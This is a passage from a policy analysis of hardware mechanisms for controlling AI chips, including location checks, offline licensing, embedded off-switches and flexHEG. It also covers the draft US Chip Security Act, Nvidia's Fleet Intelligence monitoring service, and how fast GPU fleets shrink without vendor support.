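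The next useful evidence would come from attacks on a complete system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes fitting two eight-GPU H100 servers with tools that verify, among other things, where computing takes place. An independent team would attack the system and publish the results even if the tools failed. Under the plan, Lucid would not review the tests in advance. The team's independence matters because Lucid sells verification technology.

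### Reporting how chips are used

Several researchers want to extend attestation from a chip's identity and software to what the chip is doing. O'Gara and colleagues discuss verifiable reports of how much computing a training run used and how the operator arranged the cluster. CNAS (2024) adds the training dataset to what could be verified, and stresses that this kind of verification doesn't require secret monitoring or "back doors".

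*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists several ways to collect the evidence, including trusted execution environments (sealed areas of a processor that protect a program from the rest of the machine) and small added chips that monitor memory traffic. Outsiders would learn far more from such reports than from a rough location, so commercial secrecy becomes a bigger concern. The reports also don't cover chips the owner has not declared.

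An owner who feared a cutoff could lose customers or future export approval by refusing to report. The chips themselves would keep working.

### Limiting a chip's performance

IAPS describes a RAND proposal to limit how fast suspicious chips can exchange data. The chips would still work individually, but a training job spread across thousands of them would run much more slowly. A related idea, the fixed set, would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a particular group of other chips.

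If the factory sets such a limit permanently, the buyer knows what it is getting and nobody gains a new power over the chip later. But whoever runs a location check can slow the chip after the sale if the limit depends on passing that check.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that deactivate or limit themselves after moving to an unauthorised area, or when a licence expires. If a location check controls the chip, an error caused by network congestion could stop a lawful training run, whereas the same error in a check that only produces a report leads to an unnecessary phone call. The implementation outline recommends comparing readings over hours or days, and adding automatic penalties only after thorough testing.

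### How offline licensing would work

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives the most detailed early design for offline licensing. It works like a prepaid meter:

1. A regulator creates a small file, the licence. It names one chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
2. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence. It accepts one only if the file names that chip, has a higher number than any licence already used, contains a reasonable allowance and carries a valid signature.
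3. The chip permanently records the licence number, which prevents reuse, and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. The counter goes down as the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and refuses all work until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. Alpay and Alpay list the B200's clock speed as 1.97 billion cycles a second. At that speed, the licence would last about six days of continuous use.

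None of this requires a live connection. The owner of an air-gapped cluster could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and bring the licences in on a disk. But whenever a chip lost power, the owner would lose whatever remained of its licence.

The chip's permanent memory may also have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licences. If it had room to record 100 licences over five years, each would have to last at least 18 days. Longer licences would be more convenient for owners and give them more time after a cutoff, but the control would take effect more slowly.

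Offline licensing meets all four conditions for a remote shutdown. The firmware contains a function that halts the chip, and withholding a licence renewal serves as the channel for triggering it. The regulator has the authority and the key. The owner cannot undo the halt because the chip accepts only signed firmware and signed licences. Location checking alone does not include a function that halts the chip.

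Archived software would not help either. With Petrie's firmware and sample licence, even the plain-server version of the 10,000-GPU cluster would stop in about a week unless the owner had saved up licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could prevent stockpiling by issuing new licences only after receiving signed proof that the old ones had been used.

Petrie thought a firmware update could add the system to chips already sold, in the best case within a year. He thought this would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 mining limiter, because the chip would not need to detect what kind of program it was running. Owners would still have to install the update. It would then advance a version counter inside the chip, so that the chip would refuse all earlier firmware, even if the owner had kept copies.

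That gives owners a strong reason to refuse. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update, or that owners who declined it could lose their warranty or easier approval for future purchases. Neither penalty would matter much to an owner the US government had already cut off.

Existing hardware may not be secure enough. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has the main features his design needs, including protection against loading old firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this protection is probably too weak, so new chips could be necessary. No chipmaker appears to have announced an AI chip with offline licensing by early December 2026.

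### Thousands of locks in one chip

A single firmware check gives an attacker only one target, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each new chip. Each circuit would control an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and would stop performing it without fresh permission. A smuggler would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the ones around them.

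Each security circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip the size of an H100.

Permission works differently than in the 2024 design. Each circuit generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into the hardware, so the chip holds no secret for a thief to extract.

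This makes it harder for owners to keep their chips running through a cutoff. They cannot stockpile licence files, because each file works for only one random number. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection, with satellite links or hand-carried disks as a backup. But the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a long licence does not help after a power failure. A hospital or a weather service could lose power in a storm and be unable to restart its chips until it reached the authority.

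Petrie calls the design a dead man's switch. He chose it because a regulator has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded or offline. The design would also stop the chips if the licensing authority collapsed through war or neglect, even if no one had decided to stop them.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would let one device enforce many kinds of rule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the three-part study that followed. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), covers what the system could do and what problems remain.

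*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a flexHEG as a sealed, tamper-proof box that holds an AI chip and a small supervisor processor. The supervisor monitors every instruction and data transfer, and can confirm that the chip stayed within agreed limits without revealing the chip's data. The limits might cover the total computation used in a training run, the size of a dataset or the design of a model.

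*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the supervisor into new chips or adding it to existing ones. One option would reuse the network interface controller, which connects a server to others, to control what enters and leaves the chip.

A flexHEG could do anything from reporting a location to stopping the chip, depending on the rules loaded into it, so a buyer could not judge the risk from the hardware alone. The buyer would also need to know who could change the rules and whether changes required the buyer's consent. A flexHEG whose rules could not be changed without the owner's consent would be much less threatening than one that a foreign regulator could control.

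The proposal is still largely conceptual. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel, partly to reduce risks sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a strong enough flexHEG could in principle replace location checks, because regulators could trust the chip to follow its rules anywhere.

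### Objections and replies

Opponents worry that any new control gives attackers something to exploit, an argument Nvidia's Reber made against kill switches. CAIS Action Fund replies that timing-based location checks would build on identity checks already in the chip and add no new hardware vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for hardware, but new software could still contain flaws, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would be a target for spies.

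The greatest danger in offline licensing is theft or loss of the signing key. A thief could issue licences to anyone, so smuggled chips would run freely. If every copy of the key were destroyed, every chip that relied on it would eventually stop working. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, storing keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips.

He also suggests requiring several independent regulators to sign each licence. This is the main reply to a government that fears American control, but how much it helps depends on the number of signatures. Requiring more of them makes misuse easier to stop, but also makes it easier to cut off a legitimate owner. If nine countries share control and six must sign, a single thief cannot forge a licence and the United States alone cannot block one, though any four countries acting together can. If one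 signature were enough, an owner would be very hard to cut off, but a single careless or sympathetic member could license smuggled chips.

Accidents are a more ordinary risk. A clerk could enter the wrong chip number, or a licensing office could close during a crisis. Longer licences and spare licences would reduce the danger but weaken control. IAPS and the implementation outline both acknowledge that location checks will sometimes give misleading results. Such errors are tolerable only if a person reviews the results before anything happens to the chip.

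The strongest commercial objection is that buyers would lose trust in the chips. Transformer reports that US trade groups called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome", and that mandatory surveillance features could push foreign buyers towards Huawei. A security commentator, struct (2024), compares the CNAS and RAND designs to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films or games they have bought. The comparison fits offline licensing well, because in both cases someone other than the owner controls what the device can do.

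It fits location checks less well. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that timing reveals nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip, and "not even where exactly the chip is". IAPS presents the check as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, not as a way to monitor them without their cooperation. But consent means less when owners must give it to buy chips. Buyers might also fear that a government that requires reports now will require an off-switch later, and *Superintelligence Strategy* shows that some people want that.

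Openness would address part of this problem. Petrie wants independent researchers to attack the 2024 design before anyone uses it. For the 2025 design, he suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Buyers who know about a control can also decide whether to accept it. But the microscope research suggests that checking a finished AI chip against its published design would be very slow.

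In return, buyers might get chips that the US government would otherwise refuse to sell them. Petrie argues that offline licensing could make sales possible to customers whom export controls now exclude. CAIS Action Fund says location checks would similarly let the government approve more exports without losing track of the chips. The January 2025 rule, which BIS later abandoned, is a partial precedent. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS made one type of bulk approval depend on the applicant's ability to show that chips had not left the intended country, and that BIS named signal timing as one possible method.

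A buyer in Abu Dhabi or Singapore could benefit from accepting a location check in exchange for quicker approval, since the chips would keep working even if relations with the US worsened. Offline licensing is much riskier because the buyer would pay the full price at the start and then depend on every later US administration to keep renewing the permission.

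## US law and Nvidia's location checks in practice

As of early December 2026, no US law in force appears to require AI chips to have a location check or an off-switch. Location checks may soon become compulsory, because Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make them a condition of export, and Nvidia has announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States must use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Neither the bill nor the service gives anyone a documented way to stop an installed chip. Owners have more reason to worry about how US officials or Nvidia might respond to a bad report, since officials and Nvidia control future sales, updates and repairs.

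### The Chip Security Act, clause by clause

The version of the bill that eight House members introduced in May 2025 would have required companies such as Nvidia to include location-checking technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

Lawmakers softened the bill that summer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, shows deleted words next to their replacements, so it also contains an older text, apparently the May bill. In late August Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the bill, reworked it as an amendment to a larger bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) is unfinished in places. It contains a bracketed question about which record the government would have to maintain, and two question marks in place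 of the deadline for an annual assessment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits technical help from the Trump administration and comments from industry. The approved text may therefore differ from the 2025 drafts.

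| Clause | Older text, apparently May 2025 | House drafts, July and August 2025 | Committee announcement, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips, and computers containing them, in four export-control categories or close equivalents | Same categories, but only products marketed for AI data centres | "Advanced chips" for export |
| Deadline for location checks | 180 days after the law takes effect | One year | Gives no date |
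| Location methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | Same, with audits, company certifications and timed signals as examples | Mentions location verification but no methods |
| Duty to report diversion | Commerce must impose it within 180 days | Within one year | Does not mention it |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year; includes ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Due after two years; that item is gone by August | Does not mention it |

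Under the August draft, a chip would need a location check before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A cluster that has run in Singapore since 2025 would therefore face no new requirement. If its owner sold half the servers to another company in Singapore, however, those servers would probably need a check first.

The August draft would also let the Commerce Department verify the ownership and location of chips already exported, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. These powers could apply to an installed cluster, but they do not include slowing or disabling it.

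The August draft would let an exporter comply through periodic audits at the customer's site, the timed signal exchange with a landmark server, or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, as a large US cloud provider might do in its own foreign data centres. The draft does not require a hardware-based check, so some chips could meet the requirement without any tracking software. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and timed signals as the bill's options in November 2026, which suggests that the bill still offered a choice of methods.

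The duty to report would fall on whoever holds the export licence, which may be a chip designer or server maker rather than the data centre. That company would have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that someone else was using it, or that anyone had tampered with it. Trying to disable or spoof the location check would count as tampering. The clause does not provide for any action against the chip itself.

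Lawmakers changed the study most. In the older text, its aims included finding ways to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use of chips. Commerce would have studied "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would have covered disabling a smuggled chip. By August, lawmakers had removed both items and narrowed the aim from preventing unauthorised use to detecting diversion.

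If the August deadlines survived and the president signed the bill in December 2026, Commerce would have to require location checks by December 2027 and finish the study by December 2028. It would then have up to two more years to require any improvements it had identified. The drafts mistakenly make the report on the study's results due a year before the study itself.

Under the drafts, if a large supply of foreign chips undermined the Act's goals, Commerce could first extend US export rules to those chips. If that did not solve the problem, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative justification. The waiver could free American chipmakers from location checks that were helping foreign competitors.

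### Whether the wording leaves room for a kill switch

The text of the 2025 drafts of the Chip Security Act leaves room for kill switches, as some press coverage claims. Under the August draft, nothing in the act requires the Commerce Secretary to demand mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would let a chip work only inside an approved area). But the clause does not forbid the Secretary from requiring a kill switch.

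A Secretary who wanted a kill switch might be able to use the study to justify requiring one. The study would cover "any other method" the Secretary considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and Commerce would have to require the improvements it identified. But the study would also have to examine costs, lost performance and new security weaknesses, which are serious objections to a kill switch. Chipmakers could also argue in court that Congress would not have authorised something so drastic through a general phrase. The drafts therefore leave a narrow legal opening, which a short explicit ban would have closed.

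Even then, the requirement would mainly affect future purchases. The July draft applied further mechanisms to chips before export. The August draft drops the words about export timing from the relevant clause, but it describes the mechanisms as improvements to the checks that chips need before export, so the change was probably editorial. A foreign owner would still want Congress to restore the words, because without them someone could argue that the requirement also covered chips already in use.

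BIS might not need the Act. It already attaches conditions to export licences, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. A future administration could try to make an off-switch one of those conditions for new chips.

Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman who wanted in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting, is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. Such a law could create the legal authority for a shutdown and a duty to build the function. It would be much easier to enforce on new chips than on installed ones, whose owners would first have to accept new firmware.

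### The bill's place in the annual defence act

Lawmakers have attached the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Congress has passed a version of that law every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than most bills.

In July 2026 several people told reporters that a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Sen. Jim Banks's website. Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the bill because of its cost and the Iran war. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate text under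 discussion was still its Armed Services Committee's. In November House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. Politico described this as his first public support for them, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. They expected to release the final text within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, but its final deadlines and kill-switch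 clause could still change.

The other two bills would affect supply more directly. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, and would require companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. The 2025 drafts of the Chip Security Act have no such rule for AI chips, but the MATCH Act shows that some members of Congress are willing to regulate the maintenance of equipment a customer already owns.

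### The dispute over whether location checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview published on 12 November, that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this".

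Foster is the only named witness to these conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. He also acknowledged that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, provides some support for his account by quoting Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". That statement is weaker than the one Foster reports, since a company may be able to develop a system without being ready to run it on every chip it exports.

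"Untested" was a reasonable description in March 2026 if it referred to a worldwide system, because the published tests were small. "Infeasible" is much harder to defend, because if the approved bill kept the August draft's list of methods, a company could comply by sending auditors to count servers. That is clearly possible, although it would be expensive and the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that inspectors can be fooled.

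Trade associations also wanted someone to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Companies could avoid this by starting with one group of customers, and Nvidia announced a similar plan less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared.

### Fleet Intelligence, from an option to a requirement

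Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their GPUs across several sites. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. In a May 2026 blog post, Nvidia described a free managed service, also available as an open-source project, that could map a customer's GPUs around the world, monitor their health and use cryptography to verify their integrity (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

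On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose of Fleet Intelligence had also shifted to helping customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia did not mention large cloud companies, American neoclouds, or organisations that use their own chips in the announcement. A national data centre that serves only its own government might therefore be exempt, although Nvidia did not define "neocloud".

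The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is a useful trial of the software but only about a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong a few weeks earlier. Nvidia did not say how many of the monitored GPUs were outside the United States or how many had passed a location check.

#### What the service collects

Fleet Intelligence collects technical readings from servers and measures communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Operators can use the readings to check the health and performance of their machines. The readings may also matter to a neocloud's customers, who did not choose the monitoring. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*,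 advises these customers to clarify what the monitoring means for them.

Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the delay calculation, that accuracy requires a reply within about a third of a millisecond, so Nvidia would need a server close to the data centre. The check would easily distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but might not distinguish it from Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, where a different export licence could apply.

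Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that customers use, and software on the server does the reporting. Some press reports call it "hardware tracking", which suggests a beacon inside each chip. The chip's secret key can prove which GPU is answering, but the service receives nothing from that GPU if nobody installs the software or the server has no outside connection.

A smuggler would leave the software off, but Fleet Intelligence could still help investigators by revealing which chips are missing. If a neocloud bought 5,000 GPUs and only 3,000 appeared in the service, BIS could ask where the other 2,000 were.

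#### Commands and refusals

Nvidia's published descriptions of Fleet Intelligence cover reading and reporting data, and include no command that stops a GPU, slows it or changes its settings. Outsiders can examine the open-source part of the project to see what it does on a customer's server.

By the four conditions for a remote shutdown, Fleet Intelligence provides a possible channel because it connects servers to a system that Nvidia runs, but it has no documented function that can stop the chip. An owner could probably undo any harm by removing the software, because H100s ran for years before it existed. Recovery would be harder if an intruder or a malicious update used the software to reach the rest of the server. Cautious operators could run it with as few permissions as possible and review each new version before installing it.

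Nvidia has published neither a start date for the requirement nor a penalty for refusing. Its strongest leverage is probably future supply, because a neocloud that wants to grow has to keep buying chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a business in Malaysia, told Martin that if adopting the tool helped customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

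The requirement also weakens Reber's 2025 argument that customers use Nvidia's monitoring software knowingly and by choice. Non-US neoclouds will still know about Fleet Intelligence, but they will have much less choice about using it.

### What the remote access rule and the Senate hearing add

Under the November 2026 remote access rule, a data centre operator that serves Chinese companies without the required licence could lose the ability to expand or replace its GPUs, but the rule does not switch off the ones it already has.

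Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to back it explicitly in law. The company may think a court could question the rule's current legal basis. The AI Overwatch Act also includes language against remote access by Chinese companies, so the restriction could survive a successful challenge to the rule.

BIS justified the new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries by citing a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion there. Rudometkin complained to Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Such customers have a strong incentive to accept monitoring before any law requires it.

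On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Scott's committee about export controls. Faisal reports that he acknowledged people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

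Warren asked for information about a chip's location, which is a much smaller request than a way to disable the chip. But Huang's admission makes it harder for Nvidia or BIS to ignore a suspicious location report. After such a public hearing, an official who approved more chips for a customer with unexplained gaps in its records would take a considerable political risk.

### From a failed location check to lost support

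A bad location report could still harm the owner of an installed chip through a series of human decisions. Some of these steps are based on a rule, contract or company announcement, while others are inferences about what BIS or Nvidia would probably do.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia requires a non-US neocloud to use Fleet Intelligence | Written company policy, not law | Announcement of 30 November 2026 |
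| The check fails or the operator refuses it, and Nvidia investigates | Inference | Nvidia has published no procedure, but it already verifies chips at customers' sites |
| BIS learns about the problem | Inference now; may become a written rule | Nvidia offers the tool for BIS audits; the 2025 House drafts would require licence holders to report credible signs of diversion |
| BIS delays or refuses licences for more chips | Inference | Existing rules let BIS refuse licences, but none makes refusal automatic after a failed location check |
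| Nvidia ends software licences or support | Written contract power; its use here is an inference | The enterprise agreement allows termination when Nvidia reasonably judges it necessary to comply with the law |
| Installed chips lose performance or features | Documented for virtual GPUs; inference for plain servers | Unlicensed virtual GPUs slow down, while plain servers gradually lose compatibility and spare parts |

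The Chip Security Act would strengthen the early steps of this sequence by giving Commerce better information and imposing a duty to report. Its 2025 drafts do not require BIS to refuse the customer's next licence or Nvidia to withdraw support. BIS could make the later steps harsher by ending the May 2026 guidance's temporary exemption for use and servicing.

Suppose a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur runs 5,000 H200s, and a change in its internet route makes the chips' replies to location checks too slow to rule out that they are in China. Nvidia would probably ask for an explanation and might send someone to count the servers. If all 5,000 chips were there, the matter should end with a corrected record.

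If the company refused the visit, or if 2,000 GPUs were missing, BIS might delay the company's next order and Nvidia might end its support. The remaining 3,000 GPUs would keep running on bare metal with archived software, but the company could no longer count on Nvidia for repairs. If the GPUs relied on Nvidia's cloud licence server instead, they could drop to idle performance about a week after Nvidia closed the company's account.

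## How long chips last without the maker's support

A cluster that loses Nvidia's support shrinks as its hardware breaks, but field data suggest that this usually happens slowly. If an owner started with 10,000 GPUs and never repaired one, between about 7,500 and 9,800 would probably still work after three years. The lower figure is pessimistic because its failure rate includes many faults that a reset could have fixed. However, IBM has reported much higher failure rates, and a defect in one batch of chips could make any estimate wrong.

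### Faults that need a reset and faults that need a new part

A large training job runs across thousands of GPUs that must stay synchronized, so a fault in one server usually stops the whole job. Operators therefore keep careful records of interruptions, and most published failure rates count these rather than dead chips. Interruptions far outnumber dead chips because operators can fix many faults without Nvidia, by restarting a program, resetting a GPU or rebooting a server.

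Lablup, which makes software for managing clusters of AI chips, and its partners recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026).

| Failure | Number | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the NVLink connection between GPUs | 5 | Reset the GPU |
| Memory error that the chip contained | 2 | Restart the program |
| Server lost contact with a GPU | 2 | Reboot the server |
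| GPU System Processor stopped responding | 1 | Reset the GPU |
| Server unreachable | 2 | Depends on the cause |
| Other, such as slow performance | 5 | Depends on the cause |

A recurring fault can still mean that a part is wearing out. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) reports that one server in another cluster lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months.

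Estimates of how many training failures a simple restart can fix vary widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 22.7% for 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% for a study of 256 GPUs. It groups hardware resets with repairs and replacements, so some of the other 77% of failures at ByteDance may not have needed new parts.

ByteDance's wider records suggest that broken GPUs cause only a small share of the incidents in its training jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 jobs over three months. GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs accounted for only 264 of them. Some hardware faults were probably recorded among the 19,968 CUDA errors, which can also come from programming mistakes. Engineers traced 62 cases of illegal memory access in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs and found that 41 came from users' code.

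### How often GPUs fail

The most familiar failure rate, about 9% a year, comes from Meta's 2024 training of the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, the job had 419 unexpected interruptions, including 148 from GPU failures and 72 from faults in GPU memory. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* scales those 220 faults up to a full year to get the 9% rate. Meta reported the GPU failures as 30.1% of the interruptions, but 148 is 35% of 419. If the percentage is correct, the yearly rate is about 8%.

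A bigger problem is that the 9% figure counts every interruption as a lost chip, so it is more useful as a pessimistic case than as a best estimate.

Meta's newer data show a lower interruption rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 job, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computing fell from the top cause of interruptions to fourth, which they credit to fixes for specific faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Memory faults became the top cause.

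Of the 678 interruptions in the newer job, 214 came from GPUs or their memory. Applying the Tom's Hardware method to those 214 gives a rate of 3.3% a year. Another 122 came from devices attached through PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, and some of those devices were GPUs. Including all 122 would raise the rate to 5.2%.

Studies that come closer to counting dead chips find lower rates. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, examined 855 days of records from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. Its 848 older GPUs, A40s and A100s, logged 63,253 errors, but a single GPU produced 99% of the largest category. Six GPUs had serious memory errors and four had run out of spare memory rows. Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced these chips. Most of the problems occurred during testing, so an owner who lost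 the maker's support soon after delivery would be unable to get replacements when they are most useful.

In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 V100 GPUs entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year without vendor support. This is the best match for a fleet cut off from its maker. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with resets. The other eight needed new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. This is encouraging, but they had stress-tested the GPUs and rejected unsuitable ones before the year began. One GPU failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and the true rate could be several times higher.

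| Cluster | Size and period | Faults used for the estimate | Yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 220 interruptions from GPUs or their memory | 9% |
| Meta, newer job | About 32,000 GPUs, roughly 74 days | 214 interruptions from GPUs or their memory | 3.3% |
| Delta | 848 A40s and A100s, 855 days | At most ten GPUs with the two memory problems | 0.5%, memory only |
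| Second-hand cluster | 128 V100s, one year | One replaced GPU | 0.8% |

These records are all short compared with those of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) covers 19,319 Titan GPUs, of which 1,127 first failed by losing contact with their server and 3,093 by having an uncorrectable memory error. These failures affected 22% of the GPUs over more than six years, or roughly 4% a year, although some of those chips may have worked again after a reset.

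Titan also shows that an average can mislead. Its operators had to replace many GPUs before late 2015 because of a system-wide defect, according to *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025). *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports that the older batch of GPUs failed far more often than the newer one. An owner with the older batch and no supplier would have had serious difficulty keeping the system running.

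Failure rates at IBM are the strongest evidence for a faster decline. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many faults needing repair by the vendor. Even 2% a month compounds to 21.5% a year. These rates probably cover faults anywhere in a server, so applying them to GPUs alone would overstate the loss of chips. But an owner without the maker's support would have to deal with the other faults too.

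### A simple model of a shrinking fleet

The earlier example of a 10,000-GPU cluster after a cutoff ignored hardware failures. A simple formula adds them:

working chips after t years = N × (1 − r(1 − p))<sup>t</sup>

If 9% of working chips suffer a hardware failure each year and none are repaired, about 7,536 of an initial 10,000 still work after three years. If the owner gets two thirds of the failed chips repaired, the net loss drops to 3% a year and about 9,127 still work after three years.

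The results below are illustrations, not forecasts. They show how much the answer depends on which failure rate is right.

| Yearly failure rate | Source of the rate | Left after 3 years, no repair | Left after 3 years, two thirds repaired | Left after 5 years, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Second-hand V100s | 9,762 | 9,920 | 9,606 |
| 3.3% | Meta's newer job | 9,042 | 9,674 | 8,455 |
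| 5.2% | Same job, with all PCIe faults | 8,520 | 9,489 | 7,657 |
| 9% | Llama 3 | 7,536 | 9,127 | 6,240 |
| 21.5% | Low end of IBM's range | 4,837 | 8,000 | 2,981 |

At the high end of IBM's range, only about 1,600 of the 10,000 chips would be left after three years without repairs.

The model assumes chips fail at a constant rate, but on Delta the serious memory faults came early, and a fleet's failure rate may rise again as its parts wear out. The model also treats failures as independent, so it would not account for a defect like Titan's.

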